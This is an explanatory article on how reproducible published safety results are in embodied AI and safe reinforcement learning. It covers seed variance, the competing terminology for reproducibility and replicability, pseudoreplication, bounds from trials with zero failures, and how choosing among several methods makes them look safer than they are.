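# How Reproducible Are Published Safety Results in Embodied AI Research?

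## Embodied safety results and what it means to reproduce them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a body, such as a robot arm, a legged robot, a car, or a simulation of one. Researchers call the controlling software a *policy*, a trained function that takes in sensor readings and outputs the next movement. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Trial and error with a heavy machine can break things and injure people, so many researchers look for training methods that make policies safer. A paper in this field typically proposes a method and supports it with a numerical result, such as fewer collisions than an existing method (the *baseline*).

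One team produces that number, usually on one set-up and from a handful of training runs. Other researchers then build on it, and engineers may pick a method because of it, so it matters whether another team would get the same number, or at least reach the same conclusion.

### What a safety result looks like

Safety claims from simulation are usually about average cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated arenas where a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones and fragile objects. Every time step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the *cost* of the episode (one attempt at the task), which is recorded separately from reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, incurred high costs when trained on reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian,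 a version with an adjustable safety penalty, cut the excess over the cost limit to about 3% of PPO's, averaged over 18 environments, but it earned only about a quarter of PPO's reward.

On hardware, researchers count collisions or other violations directly. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a real Franka arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard. Its safety filter replaces a doubtful action with a recovery movement. The arm had 15 ± 4 unsafe events per three-hour training session with this filter, 35 ± 3 with a rival filter and 56 ± 7 with no filter, with three sessions per condition.

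When a language model plans a robot's actions, safety claims concern avoiding hazards and often refusing instructions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, which has 750 household tasks, with instructions such as putting bread on the stove and turning the stove on. The most cautious of eight agents refused 10% of the openly hazardous tasks. *MADRA* (2025) presents a method in which several models debate the risk of an instruction. It reports much better results on its own test, where the method rejected 92% of unsafe instructions and carried out 73% of safe ones.

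For driverless cars, the safety result is a crash rate per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering roughly 50 million autonomous miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo itself estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

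These figures have different denominators (an episode, a training session, an instruction and a mile), so one cannot be converted into another. They also cover different stages. The USB figure counts what went wrong while the arm was still learning, whereas the Safety Gym figure describes the policy at the end of training.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of the simulation work shares one mathematical frame. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At step $t$ the policy $\pi$ observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost $c_t$ at every step and a limit $d$, the *cost threshold*. For an episode of $T$ steps the problem is

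$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all episodes the policy might produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose total cost per episode averages $d$ or less.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. Ray and colleagues argued against this, because nobody can tell before training which penalty will give which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They maximise $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the two averages above, and raise the weight $\lambda$ while the measured cost is above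 $d$.

The usual threshold in the Safety Gym family is $d = 25$, for episodes of 1,000 steps. The software leaves the threshold to the user, but Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their own experiments, and later work has kept it. A policy can therefore spend one step in forty of every episode inside a danger zone and still count as safe.

The constraint also bounds only the average cost, not the cost of the worst episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is well within the limit, although one episode in ten costs four times that limit. *SteinGate* (2026) also objects that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many harmless runs.

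Trained policies can stay under a cost limit on average and still far exceed it in their worst episodes. On a box-pushing task, a policy that Tetteh and Fleming trained with their own method had a mean cost of 20, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. They also tested standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. Across the nine pairings of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine, the mean also exceeded the limit, so the average alone was enough to show the violation. Results were better on simulated running tasks with a speed limit, where several methods kept even the worst tenth of episodes within the limit.

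### From a random seed to the word "safe"

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster benchmark in the Safety Gym tradition and tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods on it. Only PPO-Lagrangian stayed under the cost limit on all eight tasks at both of the harder difficulty levels. For each task, they trained policies from ten random seeds for 500 million steps each. They ran each final policy for 128 evaluation episodes, averaged the cost and compared the outcome with the limit of 25. Variation at any of these steps could change the result.

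A random seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the neural network's initial weights and the noise used for exploration. Training with a different seed produces a different policy, and the difference is sometimes large.

Fixing the seed is not enough to make a training run repeatable, because graphics processors can do the same sums in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) controlled every source of randomness and got exactly the same learning curve in five runs. When only the graphics processor was free to vary, small errors compounded over training until the results differed. The paper measured reward, but there is no obvious reason why cost would not vary too, since it comes from the same policy.

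Training software saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers must choose which one to test. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, picking the best of about 20 checkpoints raised success rates by 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points on average, depending on the method, compared with a rule fixed in advance (the mean of the last five). The gap is partly luck, since the highest of 20 noisy scores is too high on average, but some policies also got worse later in training. On one task, a method's success rate peaked at 97.0% and finished at 27.2%. These figures are success rates, but reporting the checkpoint with the lowest safety cost would bias a safety result in the team's favour in the same way.

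Results depend on the number of evaluation episodes, the layouts in them, and what counts as a violation. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a shield for robot arms that work near moving hazards. By its main count, collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27% with the shield. When only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard were counted, they fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The four systems tested ranked the same under both counts, but the shield removed about 58% of collisions by the main count and about 76% by the narrower one.

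Algorithms often train on discounted costs, in which later violations count less, but papers then report the undiscounted sum. Papers also average results over seeds and tasks, so a low overall figure can hide a task on which the method fails or a single seed that produced a dangerous policy.

Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if the worst tenth of episodes stays within the limit for every seed. On a walking task, their own method passed with four of five seeds and failed with the fifth, at 28.3. The average over the five was 10.7, far below the limit. They did not call the method safe, but a team that judged by the average would have done so from the same data. Abstracts give even less detail. The *SEVI* abstract reports 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with the rival filter. The 57.1% reduction was on the real arm, which still had about 15 unsafe events per session.

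### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Three words describe ways to check such a result. The definitions here follow *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), which builds on those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing.

- *Repeatability*: the original team gets the result again with its own code and data.
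- *Reproducibility*: a different team gets the result with the original team's code and data.
- *Replicability*: a different team gets the same or a compatible result with different code or data. In robotics, this can also mean a different simulator or a different robot.

A team that downloads the CRAX code and retrains PPO-Lagrangian is attempting a reproduction, while a team that writes PPO-Lagrangian from the published description and trains it in another simulator is attempting a replication. ACM also specifies that the second team should get the measurement "with stated precision", so the original paper needs to report a margin of error. If it gives only an average cost of 19, nobody can tell whether a second team's 27 agrees with it.

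Readers of older papers have to be careful, because "reproducibility" and "replicability" have swapped meanings. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data. ACM adopted the opposite convention in 2016, drawing on the vocabulary of physical measurement, though *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) points out that this vocabulary has no entry for "replicability". Some roboticists objected to ACM's convention, and *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) urged researchers not to follow it. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped the two terms to match other sciences.

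| Who redoes the work, and with what | Claerbout | ACM, 2016 to 2020 | ACM since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team, same set-up | (no term) | Repeatability | Repeatability |
| Different team, authors' code | Reproducibility | Replicability | Reproducibility |
| Different team, own code | Replicability | Reproducibility | Replicability |

The US National Academies use the words in much the same way as ACM now does, and *Stability is Stable* (2023), a paper on the theory of learning algorithms, renamed a mathematical concept to match this usage. However, the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) concluded that most published computing work still seemed to rely on the old definitions. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), written for policymakers, uses "replicability" for a check on the same experimental set-up and "reproducibility" for a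 check on a different one, and notes that ACM has since changed its terms. Readers therefore learn little from a sentence such as "the result was reproduced" unless they know whose code was run.

### How a reproducible result can still be wrong

A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported number, but not that the number supports the claim. Raff and colleagues cite an example from metric learning, another area of machine learning, where researchers changed several things at once relative to older baselines and credited the whole gain to their new idea. Rerunning their code would have reproduced the same misleading gain.

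Rerunning an experiment would likewise fail to reveal an unfair comparison in safe reinforcement learning. Tomilin and colleagues varied PPO's clip parameter, a general setting that limits how far a single update can move the policy. On a pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of FOCOPS, a competing method. A second team that kept the setting at 0.3 would correctly reproduce the ranking with FOCOPS ahead. Cost was less sensitive and stayed near the limit under most settings for PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods. In this benchmark, the choice of settings casts more doubt on claims about which safe method performs best than on claims about whether a method is safe.

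A safety measure can also mislead when it is read without a measure of task performance. One baseline in *MADRA* rejected 85% of unsafe instructions but completed only 32% of the safe ones. In Tetteh and Fleming's box-pushing task, a standard Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 8, well within the limit, but a reward of zero because the robot didn't do its job. More reruns would only confirm the low cost and would not correct the mistake of reading it without the reward.

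If a team releases deterministic code, anyone can reproduce its result exactly, even if that result came from a lucky random seed. Checking whether luck explains the result requires new training runs with other seeds.

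## Training the same method again with different random seeds

The early experiments that retrained a method with different random seeds measured only reward. Two studies from 2026 also measured safety cost. One of them trained the same method twice with the same seeds and got different results.

### One algorithm compared with itself

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an established learning algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group, as a paper comparing two methods might average five runs of each. The two average learning curves differed significantly in a t-test (p = 0.0016), meaning that groups drawn from the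 same distribution would rarely differ so much. A reader who saw the curves labelled as two algorithms could have concluded that one was better. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the same procedure gave no significant difference (p = 0.18).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports identical statistics for the HalfCheetah test. The two papers share several authors and almost certainly describe the same experiment, so the second does not confirm the first. The p-value also needs some caution because it comes from averaging many t-tests along the learning curve, which is not a standard method.

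A single split of ten runs shows that a false difference can occur, but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated the frequency in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They first compared the DDPG algorithm with itself on HalfCheetah, with five seeds in each group, and got a "significant" difference (p = 0.031). They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted how often two statistical tests gave a significant result. The expected rate was 5%. With five runs per group, the rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's t-test and near 10% for a bootstrap test.

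Perhaps one in every ten or twenty comparisons produces a false winner. A paper that tests its method against six baselines on eight tasks makes 48 comparisons, so it would contain between two and five false differences even if all seven methods were equally good.

Using too few seeds can also hide real differences. In another example from Colas and colleagues, two variants of DDPG had average rewards of about 3,500 and 4,900. If that gap was real, a t-test with five seeds per variant had a 51% chance of missing it, and ten seeds reduced the chance to 19%. The researchers then ran ten seeds per variant and found a significant difference.

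### Claims drawn from a handful of runs

Deep reinforcement learning papers commonly use 3 to 10 runs per task, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). To test how such small numbers affect published claims, the team trained five existing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games. They then drew many small sets from the 100 runs, each the size used in the original papers, and recomputed the headline score (the median across games) for every set. The scores varied widely, and several published figures were far above or below the typical outcome. The literature had probably ranked one pair of algorithms in the wrong order. Estimating the median precisely took 50 to 100 runs.

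They also re-examined results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that is closer to robotics. Most algorithms did not consistently outrank the ones they were supposed to improve on. All of these results concern reward, so they don't show how much safety cost varies from seed to seed.

Most projects cannot run 100 seeds, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended two statistical tools that extract more information from a few runs. To illustrate both, suppose a team trains a safe method from eight seeds, and the resulting policies have average costs of 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22 and 90, against a limit of 25.

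The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Here it drops 12, 14, 22 and 90 and averages 15, 17, 18 and 20 to give 17.5, while the ordinary mean of all eight runs is 26.

A *bootstrap confidence interval* estimates how much an average would change if the team repeated the experiment. A computer draws eight numbers at random from the eight costs, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. About a third of these samples of eight leave out the bad run and average around 17. A few include it three times and average around 44. The interval for the mean runs from roughly 15 to 45, so the team cannot tell from these eight runs whether the method meets the limit. For a benchmark with several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues use a *stratified* bootstrap, which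 draws separately within each task before combining the scores.

The interquartile mean suits reward better than cost. A few extreme scores cannot dominate it, but in a safety test the extreme score may be the most important finding. In the example, the method's interquartile mean cost is well under the limit because the calculation excludes the one dangerous policy.

The bootstrap has a different weakness because it can only resample the runs that exist. If the team had stopped after three seeds with costs of 14, 17 and 18, the interval would have been exactly 14 to 18, with no sign that another seed could produce a policy with a cost of 90. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs were too narrow and that ten runs were enough. Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

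The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues pooled runs over 26 games, so ten runs per game gave them 260 scores, while Colas and colleagues compared algorithms on one task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also looked at a single task, a small navigation problem called PuddleWorld, and its results were closer to Colas and colleagues' recommendation. With ten runs, four of the intervals it tried missed the average over 250 runs. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals in that example. Safety verdicts usually apply to one task at a time, so the larger recommended number of runs is more relevant to them.

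### Twenty seeds on a safety benchmark

Tomilin and colleagues tested how the number of seeds affects results on CRAX, their safety benchmark. They trained eight methods (the seven safe ones and plain PPO) with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks, 1,280 runs in total. The 95% confidence interval around the average final score was about ±90% of that average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Using more than five seeds narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks.

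Much of the early drop follows from arithmetic. The usual interval around an average of $n$ runs has a half-width of

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that allows for the difficulty of estimating $s$ from few runs. That works out at $9.0s$ for two runs, $2.5s$ for three, $1.2s$ for five, $0.7s$ for ten and $0.5s$ for twenty. Going from three seeds to five should therefore halve the width whatever the method, and it very nearly did.

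Each of these percentages is an average over all eight methods and over both reward and cost, so the experiment gives no separate figure for how quickly uncertainty about cost shrinks. Uncertainty expressed as a percentage of the average also doesn't show whether a method is safe. A method with a cost of 2 ± 1 has a half-width of 50% but is well below the limit of 25. One with a cost of 24 ± 3 has a half-width of only 12.5%, but its range includes the limit, so it is unclear whether the method is safe.

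The half-width also varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, it was around 5% on two navigation tasks, Point Goal and Point Circle, and around 30% on three others: pushing a block, walking along a path dotted with hazards, and walking with some legs held off the ground. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, although by the formula above, doubling the seeds should have cut it by about a third. Tomilin and colleagues explain that training occasionally fails to produce a useful policy. A few such failures among otherwise similar runs keep the spread large, and a team that runs only a handful of seeds may not see any.

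That appears to have happened on two tasks, block-pushing and reaching with a two-jointed arm, where the interval was *narrower* with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 gave different ones. A team that stopped after three would have reported a precise result, with no sign in its own data that the precision was misleading.

### Training twice from the same seeds

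The second safety study is *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) by Tetteh and Fleming, whose work on worst-case episodes appeared earlier. They tried to make simulated cars safer with CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. During training, CLIP compared each view of the car with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and its scores supplemented the ordinary reward in PPO-Lagrangian. They trained several set-ups more than once, so the study is useful here whether or not CLIP helps.

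In five pairs of identically configured training runs on a simulated race track, reward differed by as much as 47% within a pair. In four of the pairs, one run had more than twice the cost of the other in at least one epoch (a block of 20,000 training steps). The cost result is less serious than it sounds, because a long training run has many epochs and a single noisy one is enough for a pair to count.

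Tetteh and Fleming made a stronger comparison on a harder version of the track. They trained one configuration from five seeds, then repeated all five runs with the same seeds, using a cost limit of 25.

| Seed | Final cost, first training | Final cost, second training | Average of last ten epochs, first | Average of last ten epochs, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
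| 123 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 21.7 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 23.1 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Mean | 22.4 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.9 |

Seed 789 gave a safe policy the first time and an unsafe one the second, judged by the final epoch. Seed 456 went from clearly over the limit to less than half of it, judged by the last ten epochs. The five-seed mean was under 25 in all four columns, so the conclusion about the method held even though conclusions about individual seeds did not. However, these costs are a poor measure of safe driving, because none of the policies tested on this track completed even one of its seven stages, and low cost mostly meant that the car had not gone far.

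On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the main safety measure was the share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit, which Tetteh and Fleming call catastrophes. With ten seeds per method, the rate on the hardest setting fell from 31.6% with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian to 19.4% with the CLIP scores. Changing only the seed made a larger difference, with rates ranging from 14% to 60% among the ten ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies.

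Tetteh and Fleming later trained the CLIP version again from five seeds. They meant to test a changed setting, but the change never took effect, so they accidentally repeated their own experiment. This time the rate was 27.6%, which reduces the improvement over the same baseline from 12.2 percentage points to 4.0. On the four seeds used in both sets, the two trainings differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the claimed improvement. On the two easier settings, the repeats differed by about 7 points.

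The paper concludes that the direction of the effect is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise. That seems fair, since pooling all 15 CLIP runs gives a rate of about 22%, still well below the baseline's 31.6%. But the researchers trained the baseline only once per seed, and its rate might have changed just as much with more runs.

### Why the same seed can give a different policy

One cause is the rounding on graphics processors described earlier. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says exact repeatability is often impractical on such hardware. Similar variation can arise when many copies of a simulator run in parallel and return their data in a different order each time.

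In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, whereas in most other kinds of machine learning the data stay the same whatever the model does. A rounding error can slightly change one action and therefore the robot's next position. This changes what the robot experiences next and what it learns. After a million steps, two runs that initially differed only by a rounding error may have little in common.

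Some simulators also draw random numbers that the seed does not control. Bullet Safety-Gym, another benchmark that Tetteh and Fleming used, does not return to the same starting state when given the same seed. MetaDrive can place different traffic on the same road every time it resets, and a simulator that stays open between episodes carries over some of its state. To test finished policies, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and opened a fresh simulator for every episode. When they repeated five episodes this way, reward, cost and length were identical, so the 11.5-point difference between trainings arose during training and not in the final test. They left the traffic random during training so that the policies would encounter varied situations.

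Researchers often run two methods on the same list of seeds and compare them pair by pair, hoping that some of the random variation will cancel out. It did not in the MetaDrive results, which weakens the case for this design. Across the ten shared seeds on the hardest setting, the two methods' catastrophe rates had a correlation of about −0.3, so a seed that led to more catastrophes with one method tended, if anything, to lead to slightly fewer with the other.

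### How many seeds papers use

Early papers normally used five or fewer seeds. Colas and colleagues noted that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used at most five. Both this finding and Agarwal and colleagues' range of 3 to 10 seeds describe deep reinforcement learning in general, not safety research.

A few recent safety papers can serve as examples, though not as a representative sample:

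- Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for the main CRAX results.
- Tetteh and Fleming used three, five and ten seeds on the easy, medium and hard settings of MetaDrive. On the race track most methods had three, and the baseline that best matched their own method had two.
- In their study of worst-case episodes, the same two researchers used five seeds on the walking task.

All three papers examine how reliable safety results are, so their seed counts may well be higher than usual.

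### Whether five to ten seeds are enough

Three seeds per method are too few for almost any comparison. In an exact permutation test, the p-value is the fraction of ways to divide the runs into two groups that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, even if all three runs of one method beat all three runs of the other. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004.

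Beyond that, the number depends on how large an effect the team wants to detect and how much the runs vary. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot study to measure the variation, followed by a calculation. For two methods whose results have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ across seeds, the standard approximation for the number of seeds per method is

$$n \approx 7.8\,\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{\Delta^2},$$

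where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor 7.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting it in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

On the hardest MetaDrive setting, the catastrophe rates had standard deviations across seeds of 12.9 and 9.4 percentage points. Detecting the 12.2-point reduction that Tetteh and Fleming reported would take about 14 seeds per method, and detecting a reduction half that size would take about 54. Ten seeds were therefore slightly too few for the reported effect and far too few for a modest one. The formula also tends to underestimate the number of seeds needed, because the variation measured in a small pilot is usually too low. Colas and colleagues suggest at least 20 runs in the pilot.

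Showing that a method stays under a cost limit doesn't require comparing it with another method, and the number of seeds needed depends on how close its average cost is to the limit. If the interval's half-width is 22% of the average, as in CRAX with five seeds, the average must be below about 20.5 for the whole interval to fit under a limit of 25. On a hard task with a half-width of 30%, it must be below about 19. Lagrangian methods often end up closer to the limit than that, because they relax the penalty whenever cost drops below it. Five seeds may be plenty if the average cost is 8, but even 20 may be too few if it is 23. The interval also describes only the average over seeds, and detecting a rare dangerous policy takes far more runs.

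The usual objection to running more seeds is the computing they require. Five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the full Atari benchmark take over 1,000 days of processor time, according to Agarwal and colleagues. They doubted that faster computers would solve the problem, because researchers move on to benchmarks that need more computing as soon as they can.

The objection is now much weaker for simple simulated robots. CRAX runs both the physics and the training on the graphics processor, and one 500-million-step run of PPO on the arm-reaching task takes 13 minutes, so twenty seeds would take under four and a half hours. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on a single processor, and estimate that the older Safety-Gymnasium software would have needed almost a year. Some experiments can't be sped up this way, because the simulator behind CRAX cannot yet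 model some kinds of collision and software cannot make a physical robot run faster.

Tetteh and Fleming could have got a firmer answer from the same computing time by testing fewer variants with more seeds. They recorded 4,222 hours of processor time for training. A pair of runs on the hardest MetaDrive setting, one per method, took about 10.5 hours, so 54 seeds per method would have taken around 570 hours, less than a seventh of the total. They used much more time on the race track, where 11 methods on three levels with three seeds each made 99 runs, many of them around 20 hours long. Three seeds per variant were too few to establish a difference between any two variants at the usual 5% level.

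## How few seeds and few trials make a method look safer than it is

Researchers calculate a reported average cost by training policies from a few seeds, then testing each policy for a number of episodes. Training and testing both add noise, and running more test episodes reduces only the noise from testing.

### Two layers of noise

Suppose a team trains $S$ policies and tests each one for $E$ episodes. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of true average cost between policies from different seeds, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between episodes of a single policy. If all the draws are independent, the variance of the reported mean is

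$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{C}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{S\,E}.$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the reported mean and the true mean. With invented values of $\sigma_b = 15$ and $\sigma_w = 40$, the standard error is as follows.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 6.8 |
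| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.2 |

A hundred episodes spread over ten seeds give a better estimate than a thousand episodes from one seed. A team with one seed can only measure the spread between episodes, so it would calculate a standard error of $40/\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.3$ when the real one is 15.1.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. According to *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, the sample size grows only when researchers apply the treatment to more experimental units. In safe reinforcement learning, the treatment is the training method, so the unit is the training run. If the claim is about one finished policy, the unit is the episode, so a thousand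 independent episodes count as a thousand observations.

Even episodes are not always independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has the robot do one job after another without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the earlier ones left. It therefore recommends treating the whole session as one observation.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the 12.2-point drop in catastrophes on the hardest MetaDrive setting by testing ten policies per method for 50 episodes each. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would give a 95% interval of about 7 to 18 points. They resampled whole seeds instead and got 3.2 to 21.8 points, about 1.7 times as wide. By the formula above, the limited number of test episodes explains at most a quarter of the variance between the baseline's seeds, so unlimited testing of the same policies would have reduced the standard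 error of the baseline's catastrophe rate only from about 4.1 points to 3.5.

An interval can also leave out training noise entirely. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods with three seeds each, but its intervals reflect only the random choice of test tasks. On a task called DarkRoom, the interval for the difference in cost excluded zero even though one of the three seeds showed a difference in the opposite direction. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a study of task success at the Toyota Research Institute, the TRI LBM Team (2025) states that its intervals describe individual checkpoints and do not capture randomness from training.

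The formula doesn't account for the choice of test layouts. Teams often test every policy on the same set of layouts, as Tetteh and Fleming did. If those layouts happen to be easy, every policy looks safer than it is, and adding seeds doesn't correct this.

### When a test records no failures

A safety test on hardware often ends with no failures at all. The usual interval for a proportion is useless here, because its width shrinks to zero when the observed rate is zero. An exact bound is easy to derive, however. If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

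$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A policy that fails 10% of the time will get through ten trials without a failure 35% of the time, so ten clean trials are weak evidence of safety. For more than 30 trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the shortcut $3/n$ for the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula instead because it works at any confidence level. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 83.2%, a failure rate of 16.8%. The table gives a slightly less cautious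 14% because it puts the whole 5% error on one side, while the survey splits it between two.

The medical guide also includes questions about how thoroughly a study looked for harm and for how long, and these apply to robots too. If a contact sensor misses half of all collisions, then 100 trials with no recorded collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as nearly 6%, rather than 3%. A ten-second trial is also weak evidence of safety over an hour of operation.

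The bound applies to seeds as well as trials. Suppose a team trains three policies and tests each one enough to be certain that all three are safe. Up to 63% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe policy. If the team trains ten policies and all ten are safe, the bound falls to 26%.

### Telling two failure rates apart

It takes far more trials to show that one method fails less often than another. For true failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, the standard formula for the number of trials per method is

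$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The constants assume 80% power and a 5% significance level, as in the earlier formula for seeds. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 435 trials per method. *Physical AI* reports 356 for success rates of 60% and 70%, which agrees with the formula.

With 50 trials per method, the chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 10% to 5% is only about 15%. With 20 trials each, the method that fails twice as often will record fewer failures about 17% of the time and the same number about 21% of the time. Larger observed gaps can also be unreliable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example in which two policies differed by 18 percentage points after 20 trials each, yet the policy that scored worse had a more than 10% chance of being the better one.

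As with seeds, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. Sequential tests, such as those in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), can save some trials by stopping once the evidence is clear.

### Picking the safest of eight methods

The errors described so far were as likely to make a method look too dangerous as too safe. Selection pushes them toward making methods look safer. In a hypothetical benchmark, eight equally unsafe methods each have a true average cost of 30 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 15 between seeds. The team trains three seeds per method and calls a method safe if its average is below 25. The errors in this example are independent and normally distributed, and testing adds no further noise.

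The standard error of each average is $15/\sqrt{3} \approx 8.7$, so the limit is 0.58 standard errors below the true cost, and each method has a 28% chance of looking safe. The chance that all eight look unsafe is $0.72^8$, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one looks safe is about 93%. The lowest of the eight averages will typically be about 18, well below the limit.

| Seeds per method | A given method looks safe | At least one of eight looks safe | Typical lowest average |
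|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 93% | 18 |
| 10 | 15% | 72% | 23 |
| 20 | 7% | 43% | 25 |
| 50 | 1% | 7% | 27 |

If a second team retrained the winner with three new seeds, its expected average would be 30 again, and its measured average would exceed the limit 72% of the time. In those cases, the second team would report a failed reproduction, even though neither team had made a mistake in its code or measurements.

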